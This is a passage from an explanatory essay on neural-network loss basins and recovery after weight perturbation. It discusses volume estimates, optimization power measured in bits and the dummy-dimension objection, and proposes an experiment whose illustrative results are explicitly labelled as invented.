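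In this small setting, then, gradient descent does not reach a typical low-loss solution, but the trained networks still resemble one another. When there are only two possible answers, two networks can disagree about a picture only if one of them is wrong. Two unrelated networks that each misclassify 3.7 per cent of the test pictures therefore agree on at least 92.6 per cent. If a disturbed network agrees with its undisturbed copy on 93 per cent, it may be no closer to that copy than a network trained from scratch.

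In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) measured how often training arrives at each function. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 pictures to tell even from odd digits, and counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test digits, which can be labelled in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways. They compared a million training runs with a million draws from an approximation to guess and check. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the draws.

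These results support the rival explanation, but they don't imply that two unrelated runs will match exactly. A few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the total. If 30 labellings shared that 90 per cent equally, two unrelated runs would give identical labels only about 3 per cent of the time. The real shares are uneven, which makes matches more common. But the average run made fewer than two mistakes on the 100 digits, so two unrelated runs differ on fewer than four digits on average. An exact match after a perturbation would therefore be some evidence of a return to a particular function, but agreement on 96 digits would be almost no evidence.

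Mingard and colleagues say that how often training finds a function measures the size of its basin of attraction. This is Flint's idea with functions as the targets and random starting weights as the perturbations. Mingard and colleagues' approximation to guessing is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein argue that it therefore doesn't apply to practical ones. To reduce this problem, Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers of 1,024 neurons.

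### Proofs and volume estimates

The mathematical results on guessing depend on the shape of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies models that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements by representing the table as a product of matrices. It proves that guess and check does worse as the matrices get wider, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. A rough explanation is that the entries of a very wide random product are nearly independent, so fitting some of them gives almost no information about the others. But guessing improves as more matrices are added to the product, until it is perfect. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent generalized well throughout.

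Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider ordinary networks with ReLU units and weights drawn evenly from all those that fit the training data. Suppose a much smaller network, w neurons wide and d layers deep, already explains the data. It can be built into a large network of width W and depth D in a huge number of ways, and these take up so much room that a random draw will probably land on a good solution. The share of new inputs on which the drawn network is noticeably wrong is then at most about

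wdWD / n

where n is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound therefore starts to be useful far sooner than a count of the weights would suggest.

This theorem is the most direct support for the rival explanation. If two networks are each noticeably wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs, they nearly agree with each other on at least 98 per cent. But the theorem covers only inputs from the same source as the training data, so it gives no reason to expect agreement on unfamiliar inputs. It also assumes that some small network explains the data.

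Volume can also be estimated for a trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights, pick random directions, and find how far they can move in each before the outputs change by more than a set amount. They use these distances to estimate the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would fall inside the region around the trained weights where the outputs stay within that limit. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, their estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

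The same method gave a smaller volume for an image classifier that Scherlis and Belrose had trained to fit its training data but do badly on other pictures. Bad solutions thus seem to be rarer, as the volume hypothesis requires. But they think the hypothesis's strongest form, in which training picks solutions exactly in proportion to their volume and fit, is probably false. They also say it is unclear how accurate their estimates are.

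Scherlis and Belrose perturb a network without letting it recover, so their procedure measures tolerance to perturbation. They suggest instead estimating how many starting weights lead to a given behaviour after training, which would be the size of that behaviour's basin of attraction.

Volume arguments also can't fully explain recovery, because a perturbed network doesn't start from random weights. Liu and colleagues' classifiers first memorized random labels, then ended at poor solutions that random guessing might almost never find.

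### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* converts such volumes into a score in bits, as Dovetail does. The score rises by one bit each time the share of states at least as good as the one reached is halved. The estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits.

For recovery, the natural share is the size of the target set divided by the size of the basin of attraction. In the square-root program, for example, every starting value between −15 and 15 except zero leads to the root with the same sign. Suppose we count an estimate as correct if it is within 0.001 of a root.

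| Target set | Width of target | Width of basin | Ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The positive root | 0.002 | 15 | 7,500 | 12.9 |
| Either root | 0.004 | 30 | 7,500 | 12.9 |

The two descriptions have the same score, so we can't use it to decide which target is right. But if someone overwrites an estimate of 1.414 with −1, the program recovers under the second description but not under the first. The same question arises for a network with many equally good solutions, since doubling both the number of solutions and the range of starting weights leaves the ratio unchanged.

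The score also depends on the tolerance. If we require an estimate within 0.0001 of the root, the score for the same program rises to 16.2 bits. The effect is much larger in a large network. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, the distance we can move grows with the square root of the permitted change c, so in a network with n weights the volume grows as c to the power n/2. Scherlis and Belrose found roughly this relationship in Pythia 31M. With 31 million weights, making the permitted change ten times smaller adds more than 50 million bits.

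### Padding the score with dummy dimensions

The reader who described the program that only sets a variable to zero also objected, more generally, that we can make a system seem to be a stronger optimizer by adding any number of dummy variables that it resets to zero at every step. The basin of attraction then includes every value of these variables, while the target set includes only zero for each of them.

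For example, adding a 32-bit variable that the square-root program sets to zero on every pass makes the basin 2³² times as large and raises the score from 12.9 to 44.9 bits, but the program gets no better at finding square roots. A 64-bit variable raises the score to 76.9 bits.

Neural networks can have such dimensions without anyone adding them. Scherlis and Belrose note that some pixels were never used in their collection of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to them had no effect on the outputs. If a network trains with weight decay, these weights shrink towards zero from wherever they start. With starting values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, each weight adds about 10 bits to the network's score, so a hundred would add about 1,000 bits without changing how the network behaves.

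The reader suggested choosing the simplest adequate description of the system's states, but saw that people with different ideas of simplicity could still get different scores. Another suggestion was to consider how many other systems have the same target, since very many programs can reset a variable.

Comparisons avoid much of the problem. Giving two programs the same dummy variable adds 32 bits to both scores, so their difference stays the same. The likelihood ratio doesn't change either, because the variable returns to zero with certainty under either explanation.

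### A test that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would first make sure that the push takes the network out of its loss basin. The pushes in Kwok and colleagues' experiments did not do this, because the barriers were negligible at the moment of perturbation. One way is to train a second, unrelated network and move the first network's weights in a straight line towards the second's, past the point where the loss is highest. If the loss at the new position is lower than at that peak, the pushed weights are on the far side of a measurable barrier.

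"Out of the basin" here means only that a barrier lies on the straight line between the two sets of weights. *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected* (2025) reports algorithms that build low-loss paths between separately trained models, and argues that all low-loss weights form one connected region. If so, a network on the other side of a barrier could in principle drift back without its loss rising much.

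The experimenter should then try perturbations of several sizes and kinds, because a network that tolerates noise may not tolerate shuffled weights or a silenced layer. Each perturbed copy should keep the same optimizer state and train on the same mini-batches as an undisturbed copy, with the learning-rate schedule reset for both.

The two most important comparisons are with fresh runs and with a copy given the same perturbation but no further training. Fresh runs, trained from new random weights on the same data, show how closely any two good solutions agree. If the copy already behaves like the unperturbed network, gradient descent had nothing to correct.

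The measure should be how often two networks give different answers to unfamiliar inputs, such as distorted images or images from another dataset, because fresh runs may already agree on ordinary test images. The invented results below show the share of these unfamiliar inputs on which each network disagrees with the undisturbed one.

| Pushed, descent off | Pushed, then trained | Fresh runs | Likely explanation |
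|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% | Training found a good solution, but not the old one in particular |
| 40% | 3% | 20% | Training returned to something close to the old solution |
| 3% | 3% | 20% | The push changed little, and training corrected nothing |
| 40% | 3% | 3% | Nearly all good solutions give the same answers |

Someone who measured only the loss might find a full recovery in every row.

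The number of fresh runs limits how strong the evidence can be. Even if a pushed network is no more likely than a fresh one to end up near the old solution, it has a 1 in 21 chance of ending up closer than all of 20 fresh runs. With 99 fresh runs, the chance falls to 1 in 100. Peleg and Hein could train 2,000 because their networks were tiny, but even 20 would be very expensive for a large language model.

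Enough runs would also let us replace the invented probabilities with measured ones. Suppose 18 of 20 pushed networks end close to the undisturbed one, and so do 2 of 20 fresh runs. The likelihood ratio is again 9. But with only 20 fresh runs, the true share that end this close could plausibly be from about 1 to 32 per cent. Even if the 18 out of 20 were exact, the ratio could be as low as 3 or as high as 70.
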